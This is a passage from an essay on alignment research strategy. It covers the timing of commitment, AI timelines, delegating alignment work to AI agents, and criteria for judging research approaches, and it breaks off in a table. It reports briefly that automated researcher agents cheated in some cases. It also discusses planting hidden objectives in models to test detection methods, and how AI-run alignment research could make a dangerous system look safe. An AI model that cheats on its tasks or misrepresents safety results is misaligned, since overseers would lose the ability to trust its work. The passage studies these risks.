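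All of this assumes that new information comes from outside the team, as in Arrow and Fisher's model. A team that can learn about A only through its own experiments gains nothing by waiting. The 1974 results also hold most firmly for all-or-nothing choices. When a team can choose how much to commit, irreversibility does not always favour holding back, and a team that can assign one person to A has less reason to wait than one that must assign everyone.

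### What makes research hard to reverse

The OECD's example of an irreversible cost is equipment with a single use, such as a fishing fleet. Research teams rarely buy anything so specialised, but they make other commitments that are hard to reverse.

- Skills: two years spent on the mathematics of agency may leave a researcher with knowledge that few other projects need, and out of date on everything else. A team can begin with the parts of an approach that call for widely useful skills, such as running experiments on language models, and ask one member to keep up with the alternative.
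- Hiring: people who joined to work on A want A to continue, and some will leave if it stops. It helps to tell recruits before they accept that the project may change in month 6. A team can also bring in specialists as collaborators or on short contracts until it knows whether it needs them permanently.
- Infrastructure: software, data and computing contracts may suit only one method. Renting and borrowing keep this cost down, and so does putting off custom tools until a pilot has shown that they are necessary. Coding agents have made the problem smaller. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), they have cut the time that OpenAI's researchers need to try out experimental tools from several days to one.
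- Reputation: a team that has told funders that A works will find it embarrassing to stop. It is easier to stop if the team called A a bet from the beginning.

In economic models of investment, costs of this kind make even a rational firm slower to start a project and slower to abandon one. But reducing them by using generalists who may leave in six months will probably make the work on A worse. Being free to switch is only worthwhile if people still work on A as though they meant to finish it. In the earlier example, a committed team has a 90% chance of completing a sound A, and a half-hearted team has a 40% chance. With those odds, a committed team that can't switch can expect 9 units, while a half-hearted team that can switch can expect about 8.

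### When work on a risk is worth most

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked the wider question of when an hour of work against existential risks does the most good. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential.

Ord's reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then find that another part of the problem was more critical, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

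Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, its researchers should find out soon. People who train early can use their skills for longer, and an hour spent persuading others to join might produce a hundred hours of later work. Research may also have what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage can't begin until the previous one is finished. He was least sure about this factor, since the business examples he knew of suggested a lead of only a couple of years. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on finding the right direction and building up flexible resources such as money, influence and supporters, and leave most of the direct research until later.

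A commenter on Ord's essay doubted that research could be separated so sharply from recruiting and planning. The commenter argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only talk about research attract talkers, and that people learn things from concrete work that they can't learn from planning. Ord had already granted part of this, saying that some early research would be needed to find out whether a risk was credible and to earn academic attention.

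The argument depended on how far away Ord thought the danger was. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for preparation has now passed, and researchers can study systems that did not exist when he wrote. Nearsightedness is a much weaker reason for delay when the danger may be a few years away. Serial depth has also become more important, since an approach with five stages may no longer fit in the time left.

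Ord has since revised the dates. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he gives 2038 as his median for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. But his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100. He argues that nobody can wait for this uncertainty to resolve, because it probably won't until transformative AI is upon us.

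Ord works through a case much like approach A. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without a deadline. He guesses that when someone's best option needs five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Against this, he notes that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours direct work today. And if AI takes longer to arrive, it will arrive in a less familiar world, so approaches that rely on the details of present systems lose value.

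In an interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he still recommended a balanced portfolio. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepts Ord's wide range of dates but thinks most people should concentrate on the early ones. They disagree less about the probabilities than about how much a person can achieve if timelines are short or long.

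### Leaving the work to AI

If AI systems will soon do most alignment research, a researcher might reasonably ask whether there is any point in doing it by hand. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes the usual argument that work done today is marginal because most of the relevant work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before very powerful systems arrive. On this view, people should instead study how to get useful research safely out of future machines.

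The strength of this argument depends on the distinction in the post's title. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can finish 6 units of work before AIs can do the research themselves. If the AIs then add 1,000 units of their own, the total is 1,006, and the team has made almost no difference. If the AIs instead multiply the existing human work by 100, the team's 6 units become 600.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to expect something closer to multiplication. People can ask capable AI systems to continue an unfinished agenda. Without one, they would have to rely more on the systems' judgement about what to study. This makes the 20-month minimum less strict, since 12 months on A may be worth something if AI researchers can do the rest. A team counting on this should write down its open problems and why it thinks they matter, which researchers often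 leave until the end.

Some alignment research is easier to leave to future AIs. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, which looks like normal science, from conceptual research. People have a good record of judging normal science, but they can often check conceptual work only by thinking about it, which is a much weaker test. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives another criterion, which is how well the work divides into parts that many systems can do at once. By these standards, experiments on known failures are a good candidate for handing off, and agent foundations is a poor one. Carlsmith adds that automated empirical researchers could help automate the rest, so this difference may not last.

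Early results fit this pattern. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents made gains on known failures, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents. The comparison was somewhat unequal, since each person had at most eight hours to develop one idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The experimenters also had to discard the 2.4% of cases in which they caught cheating.

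The broadest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar reports that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

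For a team deciding what to leave to AI, where ideas come from may matter more than the completion rates. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named behind the company's two latest models. Researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed some of the newer model's ideas in conversation with an AI assistant, and one employee had no confidence that people would keep their lead for long. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI succeeds, a team that starts now will have help in about month 15 of its 24 months.

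Other evidence suggests that open-ended research by AI is further off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks whose answers anyone can check and those whose answers are hard for anyone to check. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

The most serious objection is that people may be unable to tell whether the AI's alignment research is any good. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which agents do empirical alignment work, use it to argue that the next generation of agents is safe, and take over the research once they outperform people. They argue that this plan could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Agents' studies are more likely than people's to share a mistake because the agents have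 the same weights and training data, and they can produce so many studies that people may not notice the mistake.

AI systems may also learn to speed up AI development before anyone can trust them with alignment, in which case their help with alignment would come too late. Forecasts about which kinds of research AI will take over first are not very reliable, so they justify moving some effort away from work that looks easy to automate, but not abandoning that work. OpenAI still relies on people as well as agents for this work. Its documented staff time on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, although growth picked up mostly after a security incident in July.

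### How near the deadline is

Forecasts of when these systems will arrive changed sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

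They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the conclusion. The group's earlier forecasts are a reason for some caution. At the end of 2025 it pushed its dates back, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, then moved the date for fully automated coding more than a year earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that little had changed. Less than three months later, the group changed its dates again. Forecasters should change their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a team that had planned around a single date would have had to rewrite its plan three times in a year.

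Kapoor and colleagues published their view on the same day as the November forecast. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect AI to transform society more slowly, because they think it will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the large economic and social effects to take decades.

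These forecasts are partly about different events, so an alignment team should first decide which event would make its work useless. A method for training the first superhuman AI researcher has to be ready before a company builds one, however slowly the rest of society changes. A team developing a method for supervising AI in hospitals may have many more years to finish it.

Some people hold views between these two positions. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown. Mowshowitz rejects both plans that need more time than a 2027 arrival would allow and plans that fail if 2027 passes without incident.

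### One team, three deadlines

The example of A and B can show what difference the deadline makes. As before, A needs at least 20 months to yield anything and, if it is sound, is worth 100 units after 24 months. The news comes in month 6, the team can switch freely, and it spends any remaining time on B. Work done after the deadline doesn't count.

| Deadline | Start A now, free to switch | Do B until the news | Better plan |
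|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 3 | Do B throughout |
| 24 months | 14.05 | 6 | Start A now |
| 36 months | 17.05 | 18.4 | Wait for the news |

Starting A now is urgent only under the middle deadline. With 12 months, A has no chance of succeeding, so any time spent on it is wasted. With 36 months, the team can wait to learn whether A is sound and still finish it, so waiting doesn't hurt A's chances and avoids six months of useless work if A is unsound.

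A real team doesn't know which deadline it faces. Suppose it will find out in month 6, when it also gets the news about A. If it starts A now and the deadline turns out to be 12 or 36 months, it loses at most 1.5 units. If it waits and the deadline turns out to be 24 months, it loses about 8. So it should start A if it thinks the chance of a 24-month deadline is at least about 16%.

Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz about 2028 would probably meet that threshold, but someone nearly certain of 2027 would not, and should do work that produces results within the year or that AI researchers can continue. Ord's wide range of dates puts most of the probability beyond 36 months, where waiting for the news is slightly better.

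But that advantage exists only because a decisive result is due in six months, and few alignment teams can expect one. If no new evidence is coming and the deadline is 36 months away, a team that starts A now can expect 13 units, while a team that does B throughout gets 9. The team would then gain nothing by waiting, even though it has plenty of time.

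## Comparing approaches before there is evidence for them

The calculations for approach A were based on an assumed 10% chance that it is sound and an assumed payoff of 100 units if it is. A real team has to estimate these numbers for several approaches at once, usually before any of them has produced many results. Philosophers of science have suggested what to base these estimates on, and alignment researchers have proposed some tests.

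### Peirce's economy of research

Charles Sanders Peirce thought that choosing which hypotheses to test was purely a matter of economy, which he wrote "would override every other consideration even if there were any other serious considerations". On this view, an unlikely hypothesis can deserve an early test if researchers need few resources to rule it out.

*How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) builds on Nyrup's work to turn Peirce's idea into a formula. Researchers who pursue an idea end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining undecided. Each outcome has a probability, a value and a cost. The costs can differ because an idea may be easy to confirm if true but hard to refute if false.

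Worth of pursuing = expected value of the outcomes − expected cost of reaching them

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team is considering a programme with these prospects:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Reject | 30% | 10 | 4 |
| Remain undecided | 60% | 0 | 10 |

The expected value is 13 and the expected cost is 8.2, so the programme is worth 4.8. Suppose the team redesigns its experiments so that a bad idea fails clearly, which moves 30 percentage points from "remain undecided" to "reject". The programme is then worth 9.6, twice as much, although the approach is no more likely to succeed. This matters in alignment because many studies leave the main question open.

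The formula leaves out ethics, and in this simple form it does not distinguish accepting a sound method from accepting an unsound one. It also favors ideas that take little effort to explore, which can mislead. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which deep learning makes some ideas so quick and easy to explore that scientists may overrate them. An alignment team with coding agents could make the same mistake, because the agents make a pilot easier to run without making its result any more relevant.

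### Speed as a sign of promise

Larry Laudan proposed a measure that doesn't require guessing probabilities. According to Enno Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (2025), Laudan held that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but may pursue whichever one is solving problems fastest.

Duerr and Fischer object that a field may be slow only because few people work in it. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, progressed quickly from 1915 until the late 1920s. From about 1925 to 1955 it stagnated, and physicists pushed it out of the mainstream. It revived in the later 1950s, with more researchers and more results. If a field had to progress quickly to be worth pursuing, nobody should have worked on general relativity during the decades of stagnation.

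Laudan's rule is weaker than that, because he says only that it is always rational to pursue the faster tradition, which does not make it irrational to pursue the slower one. The example also relies on hindsight, since a physicist who took up relativity in 1930 would have waited some 25 years for the revival. An alignment researcher with a deadline a few years away can't wait that long, even for an excellent theory.

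It still makes sense to divide an approach's results by the number of people working on it before calling it slow. Fast early progress can also be misleading, because researchers tend to solve a new approach's easiest problems first.

Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, would instead judge a project by how it responds to new observations and to developments in neighbouring projects. They contrast Ptolemaic astronomy with today's pseudoscientific belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. A slow project can do well by this standard. A newcomer to an alignment approach could ask what its researchers changed after their last disappointing experiment, and be wary if they changed nothing.

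### Judging an idea by its virtues

Duerr and Fischer offer a fuller account of what makes an idea promising. They use its theoretical virtues, the qualities that scientists generally want in a theory, to estimate its potential gains and the effort it will require. The potential gains are large if the idea might fit the evidence, explain a lot, connect phenomena that seemed unrelated, or lead to further discoveries. The idea will take less effort to work on if it is simple, fits with what people already know, resembles something they already understand, or comes with a plan for developing it. Newton's theory of the planets had such a plan, which helped astronomers refine their models of the solar system step by step.

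In alignment, a team could ask whether an approach explains failures already seen in models, and whether it suggests a next step if the first experiment fails. Experiments on language models often seem to require few resources, because a team can borrow data and tools. Agent foundations seems to require a lot, but its supporters hope that it will explain much more.

There is no formula for weighing the virtues against each other. Einstein and Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but Einstein thought it fit badly with the rest of physics, and Bohr disagreed. Duerr and Fischer want judges who know the science and have no personal stake in the answer. To keep their weights from being arbitrary, judges should check them against past theories they consider great successes. If a judge's weights would have ranked general relativity below some forgotten rival, that judge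 should revise either the weights or their opinion of general relativity, though two careful judges may still disagree after doing this.

Nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than people, so alignment researchers have no agreed successes of their own to compare approaches with. They have to borrow examples from other fields, and someone who borrows from physics will give more weight to deep explanation than someone who borrows from engineering. Duerr and Fischer also describe an idealised scientist whose only goals are those of science, whereas an alignment team mainly wants to prevent harm.

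Fischer's work on experiments suggests a way to avoid some of these judgements. A laboratory can be worth building because it serves several research questions, even if no single question would justify it. An alignment team that can't choose between two approaches might build something both need, such as a collection of models with hidden objectives that the team knows. This would help whichever approach turned out to be better, though perhaps not as much as working on that approach directly.

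### Projects that cannot lose

Physicists sometimes argue that a project will teach them something important whatever the result. Duerr and Fischer discuss these arguments, called no-lose theorems, using the search for the Higgs boson, a particle physicists needed to explain why some other particles have mass. From the 1980s until the discovery in 2012, physicists expected experiments at the Large Hadron Collider to be highly informative whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

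They had a good reason for this confidence. Without a Higgs boson, the standard theory gives impossible probabilities, greater than one, for some high-energy collisions. The collider could reach those energies, so if there was no Higgs boson, something else had to show up.

Alignment has no comparable theory, and no alignment project appears to have as strong a guarantee. If a team tests AI debate and the honest debater does not win more often, debate may be unsound, but the judges may also have been badly trained, or the models may have been too weak to argue well. The team would have spent its money and still not know whether to commit to debate.

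Researchers can run a fair test of a safety method that a laboratory already uses. For example, one group could train a model to have a hidden objective and ask a second group to find it with the laboratory's method. If the second group fails, the laboratory has a reason to stop trusting the method. Success would be weaker evidence that the method works, because an objective that arose by accident might be harder to find than a planted one. Neither result is much use if the laboratory would carry on as before.

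People can make almost any project sound certain to be worthwhile by saying that every result would be informative. A funder can check this claim by asking what the team would do differently after each result, and how likely an unclear result is. The argument also leaves out cost. The collider cost billions, and a project that is certain to teach something may still teach too little to justify the expense.

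### Which approach to test first

If a team can test several approaches before it commits, it has to decide which to test first. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his version, there are several closed boxes, each with a prize inside. You know how likely each possible prize is in each box, but you have to pay to open a box and see its prize. You open boxes one at a time, stop whenever you like, and keep only the best prize you have found.

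Weitzman gives each box an index, z. Leaving aside the time that each inspection takes, which Weitzman's full version includes, z is the number that solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

Here c is the cost of opening the box, x is the prize, and E means the average over all possible prizes. If you already held a prize worth z, opening this box would gain you just enough on average to cover the cost. The rule is to open the box with the highest index first, and to stop once your best prize is at least as large as every remaining index.

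Suppose testing an approach takes resources worth 2 units. A has a 10% chance of being worth 100 units, and a new approach, C, has a 50% chance of being worth 30. Each is otherwise worth nothing.

- For A, 2 = 0.1 × (100 − z), so z = 80.
- For C, 2 = 0.5 × (30 − z), so z = 26.

The team should test A first, even though A's average value is 10 and C's is 15. If A turns out to be sound, the team can stop, because C can't beat it. If the team tests C first and it is sound, A is still worth testing, since A's index of 80 is higher than the 30 the team already has.

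The order of testing makes little difference here. A team that starts with A can expect 19.7 units after subtracting what the tests use, and one that starts with C can expect 19.5. Starting with A saves 2 units in the 10% of cases where A is sound. Testing only C because it has the higher average would be a much bigger mistake, since the team could then expect only 13 units. If each test used more than 8.75 units, the team should start with C.

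The rule assumes that opening a box reveals exactly what is inside. Of the assumptions that alignment research breaks, this is the most important, because a three-month pilot rarely reveals that much. Suppose a pilot never makes an unsound A look sound, but detects a sound A only half the time. A's index then drops from 80 to 60. If the pilot detects a sound A less than about 27% of the time, the index falls below 26 and C should come first. A team therefore has a good reason to test a long shot early only if the test is likely enough to detect a sound approach.

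Weitzman also assumes that opening one box gives no information about the others. But two oversight methods may both depend on people being good judges, so a bad result for one is evidence against the other, and it can be better to start with the test that gives the most information about the remaining approaches. Approaches can also work together, while Weitzman's searcher keeps only one prize. His model assumes that every box stays available, but a grant or a training run may not be available later. His rule also forbids choosing an unopened box, though a team that runs out of time for pilots can still commit to an approach it never tested.

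### Tests that alignment researchers have used

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, made an influential case for one research direction, preparing for "prosaic AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. Prosaic AGI would be built without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano argued against people who thought useful work had to wait until researchers knew what powerful AI would look like, and against people who thought prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align.

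Ten years later, AI systems have become far more capable, largely through the kind of scaling Christiano had in mind. In *What just happened?*, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo agrees that Christiano was right about this. But Ngo thinks Christiano wrongly treated prosaic alignment and understanding intelligence as alternatives. Even if developers build AGI without understanding intelligence, researchers who do understand it might be able to align that AGI.

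*My research methodology* (2021) describes how Christiano chooses between particular ideas. He thinks of a way to train an AI system, then tries to tell a detailed story in which the system ends up badly misaligned. The story has to be plausible but need not be likely. If he finds one, he changes or drops the method, and he keeps going until he has a method for which he can't find such a story. Later that year, he and two colleagues turned this into a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it would fail.

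One person can use this process to reject an idea in an afternoon without training anything. However, it may reject methods that would have worked in most circumstances. Not finding a failure story also doesn't prove that a method is safe, because the breaker may not have thought hard enough.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on agent foundations, used a different test. According to Ngo, Soares said in 2015 that MIRI guided its research by asking what people still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler. For example, people might not know how to program a computer to pursue a goal safely even if it had unlimited computing power. In that case, faster computers won't solve the problem, and someone needs to work on the missing idea.

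In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed several well-known research plans and argued that most of them avoided the main difficulty. He expected that AI systems' abilities would at some point generalise far beyond their training but their alignment would not, so a plan that worked only before that point would fail when people needed it most.

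In 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope replied that human evolution, a common analogy for this sudden change, is not evidence for it. He argued that humans advanced so quickly because they began to pass on what they had learned to the next generation, which evolution had mostly been unable to do, and that AI training has no such obstacle for a system to suddenly overcome. If Pope is right, a plan that Soares rejected may be good. Soares's question is still useful, because to answer it a team has to say which part of the problem it thinks is hardest and what its plan does about that part, but it can't settle a disagreement about which part is hardest.

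### Does research need a theory of impact?

A theory of impact explains how a piece of research would make a difference. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had already used this standard to criticise interpretability, rejecting nearly all the benefits that supporters had proposed, such as predicting what future systems will be like and detecting deception.

In December 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind adopted a similar standard. Neel Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks and now chooses problems that matter for safety and that it can test on current models. The team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends starting most projects from a theory of impact but leaves some room for exploration.

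Ngo objected in a comment under the post. He was sceptical of choosing research by its theory of impact, by the researcher's comparative advantage, or by whether it would pay off within ten years, because he thought this steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before they had invented their theories, how mechanics or evolution would change the world. He also complained that large parts of AI safety were no longer trying to solve alignment. One of his examples was Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios. Kokotajlo replied that his group was making ambitious plans for nearly the whole problem.

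Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, answered that many people really do believe they can greatly reduce the risk through small improvements, which is how "the vast, vast majority of progress in the world happens". His examples included monitoring models' written reasoning and helping people oversee AI. He said these might prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that in advance. Another commenter agreed, and thought that looking for a complete change of approach might reduce the risk even more or might waste a lot of time.

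Ngo then clarified that he had mixed up work meant to persuade politicians with engineering work meant to make models more aligned. He was sceptical of both, but his complaint that people had stopped trying applied only to the persuasion work. He wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that people could know had worked before they relied on it. He thought agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were almost the only parts of AI safety that were reliably good. He did not know whether most of the rest helped or did harm.

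By then, the two mostly disagreed about whether engineering helps on average. Shah accepted that it could backfire, like almost anything else, but expected it to reduce risk substantially overall. He also found Ngo's position odd, because Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, and Shah thought ordinary improvements should be able to change an outcome that uncertain. Ngo admitted that few people shared his combination of views.

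Neither of them offered much evidence about research in general. Newton and Darwin are among the most successful scientists in history, and Ngo did not count the curious people who discovered nothing. Shah did not say how he measured the world's progress. The DeepMind team was less certain than either. It said that undirected research might well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagreed about how much to do. The team still thought the next interpretability researcher should be more practical, because most researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity.

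*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind post with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass and showed it to the Venetian Senate, which doubled his salary because it could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the post to include Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun.

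The revised story supports curiosity about an important question, but it equally supports curiosity that takes little time. Galileo already had the telescope, and looking up took him a few nights. Someone who spends two years on an idea because it is interesting risks much more time. Curiosity can also do harm. One commenter under the DeepMind post pointed out that curiosity drove most of the early progress in AI, which created the problem that alignment researchers are now trying to solve. Ngo answered that the field had largely stopped trying to understand intelligence when deep learning took over, but he conceded that such explanations are easy to construct after the fact.

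In *What just happened?*, Ngo adds that theories of impact are too easy to invent. The future could go in so many ways that researchers can nearly always find one in which their favourite project helps. He gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model search the internet. He remembers hearing that it would help alignment by making models more honest, and several researchers joined for similar reasons. The project led directly to ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI development.

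People can abuse other standards in the same way, by choosing whichever principles allow them to do what they already wanted. But Ngo's point affects how much a theory of impact should count. If a team can't think of any way that two years of work would help before its deadline, it has a strong reason to choose something else. A convincing theory of impact is much weaker evidence in favour of an approach, because the team could probably have written one for the other approach too.

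## How much evidence to require

Once a team has estimated how likely an approach is to be sound, it still has to decide whether that likelihood is high enough to commit. The answer depends on what people stand to lose if the team is wrong.

### Seeking truth and avoiding error

In *The Will to Believe*, James points out that anyone who wants knowledge aims both to believe truths and to avoid believing falsehoods, and that these aims can conflict. A person could avoid every error by believing nothing, but would then know nothing. Believing every claim would bring many truths and a great many errors. Clifford put avoiding error first, which James compares to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James recommends "a certain lightness of heart" about mistakes, since people make some however careful they are.

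Magnus reads this as an early version of the argument from inductive risk. Scientific conclusions go beyond the evidence, so accepting one always carries some risk of error, and no impersonal rule fixes how much risk is too much. Two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence because one cares more about avoiding a particular mistake.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the best-known case for this view in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how sure we need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be." We need very strong evidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles is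 free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Some philosophers object that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide what to do. Rudner correctly replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. But reporting a probability usually risks a smaller mistake than accepting or rejecting the original hypothesis outright. A toxicologist who reports a 2% chance that a drug is dangerous, when the evidence supports 3%, does less damage than one who declares it safe.

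Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, reject Rudner's conclusion. They accept that scientists can always be wrong, but deny that this forces scientists to use moral or social values. Scientists use statistical thresholds to decide whether data show a real effect, and they accept a theory only after several methods have supported it and ruled out its rivals. If social values set the thresholds, scientists would be more prone to wishful thinking and find it harder to settle disagreements.

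They disagree with Rudner about what scientists should conclude, and they treat practical decisions separately. An alignment researcher can satisfy both parties by reporting how likely a method is to be sound and letting whoever deploys it decide how much evidence to require, given the stakes. If the researcher reported only that the method was "not established", a hospital and a games company would get the same answer, although the hospital has much more to lose.

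### How probable A must be

The team with 24 months can work out its own threshold. If it commits irrevocably to A and A is sound, it gets 100 units instead of B's 6, a gain of 94. If A is unsound, it loses the 6 units that B would have yielded. Let p be the chance that A is sound. The commitment pays if

p × 94 > (1 − p) × 6

which is true when p is above 6%. The general rule is

Threshold = loss if wrong ÷ (loss if wrong + gain if right)

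At 10%, A is above the threshold. If A failed but still left the team with techniques worth 3 units, the loss would be only 3 units and the threshold would fall to about 3%.

So far an unsound A has been useless but harmless. It would do harm if it passed its checks and a developer relied on it. Suppose that misplaced reliance costs 1,000 units, that a sound A always passes, and that developers rely on whatever passes. If f is the chance that an unsound A passes as sound, then

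Expected value of A = 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × f × 1,000 = 10 − 900f

This is more than B's 6 units only if f is below about 0.44%. Scientists often use a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real effect. If an unsound A had a 5% chance of passing, pursuing A would be worth −35 units, which is worse than doing nothing for two years.

A false-pass rate of 0.44% is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the team would have to run its checks on about 670 unsound methods and reject every one, and those methods would need flaws like the ones A might have.

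Combining checks can help. If two checks each let through 5% of unsound methods, and they fail independently, only 0.25% will pass both. If they tend to miss the same methods, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. To bring the total below 0.44%, the second check has to catch at least 91% of the unsound methods that pass the first. A team should therefore look for checks that work in different ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines methods for training and designing aligned systems, suggests that safety evaluations are a promising addition because they are so different from those methods.

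Stricter checks may also reject a sound A. If a sound A passed only 80% of the time, the highest acceptable f would be 0.22%, half the previous limit. If it passed less than 60% of the time, A would be worth less than B even if the checks rejected every unsound method.

### Worley's case for caution

A false positive means pursuing or relying on an approach that fails, and a false negative means passing over one that would have worked. In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, G. Gordon Worley (2019) argues that alignment researchers should prefer false negatives to false positives, all else being equal. Worley expects AGI to turn out either very well or catastrophically, with little in between. Passing over a sound method delays the benefits, while trusting an unsound one could lose everything.

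Worley applies this to the assumptions researchers have to make before they can design anything. For example, an AI that serves many people needs some way to resolve conflicts between their values, and its designers might assume that it can discover objective moral truths. If there are none, the AI might wrongly settle on the Golden Rule. Worley imagines Alice, who wants to be the only person eating cake. The AI reasons that she wants others to go without cake, so by the Golden Rule she should go without it herself. Worley recommends staying undecided about moral truths because an AI that did so would avoid this mistake, though it might be slower to learn what people value.

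The second assumption concerns whether future AI will have a mind. A method designed for a mindless system should still work if the system has a mind, but a method that relies on engaging with a mind will fail if there isn't one. Worley recommends assuming there is a mind, although this looks riskier, because of what Worley calls Goodhart's curse. When people select a system because it scores well on some measure, the score tends to diverge from what they wanted. Worley thinks this will defeat any method that works only on a system's algorithms and behaviour, so researchers have to take the greater risk. This step is doubtful, because people would also need some measure of whether they had changed a mind in the right way. But Worley is right that avoiding risky methods achieves nothing if none of the safer ones can work.

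Critics of a general preference for false negatives can also object that Worley treats rejecting a sound method as a delay, which is correct only if developers wait until they have a method they can trust. If they build powerful systems anyway, rejecting the method that would have worked leads to the same catastrophe as trusting one that doesn't.

### One threshold for pursuing and another for relying

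Worley counts both pursuing research that unexpectedly fails and believing that an alignment scheme works when it does not as false positives. The second mistake is much worse. In the example, a team that pursues an unsound A loses 6 units, while a developer that relies on one loses 1,000. If relying on a sound A gains 100 units and not relying on it gains nothing, then under the general rule a developer should rely on A only if the probability that it is sound is above 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or about 91%.

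| Cost of misplaced reliance | Highest acceptable chance that an unsound A passes | Probability needed before relying on A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 4.4% | 50% |
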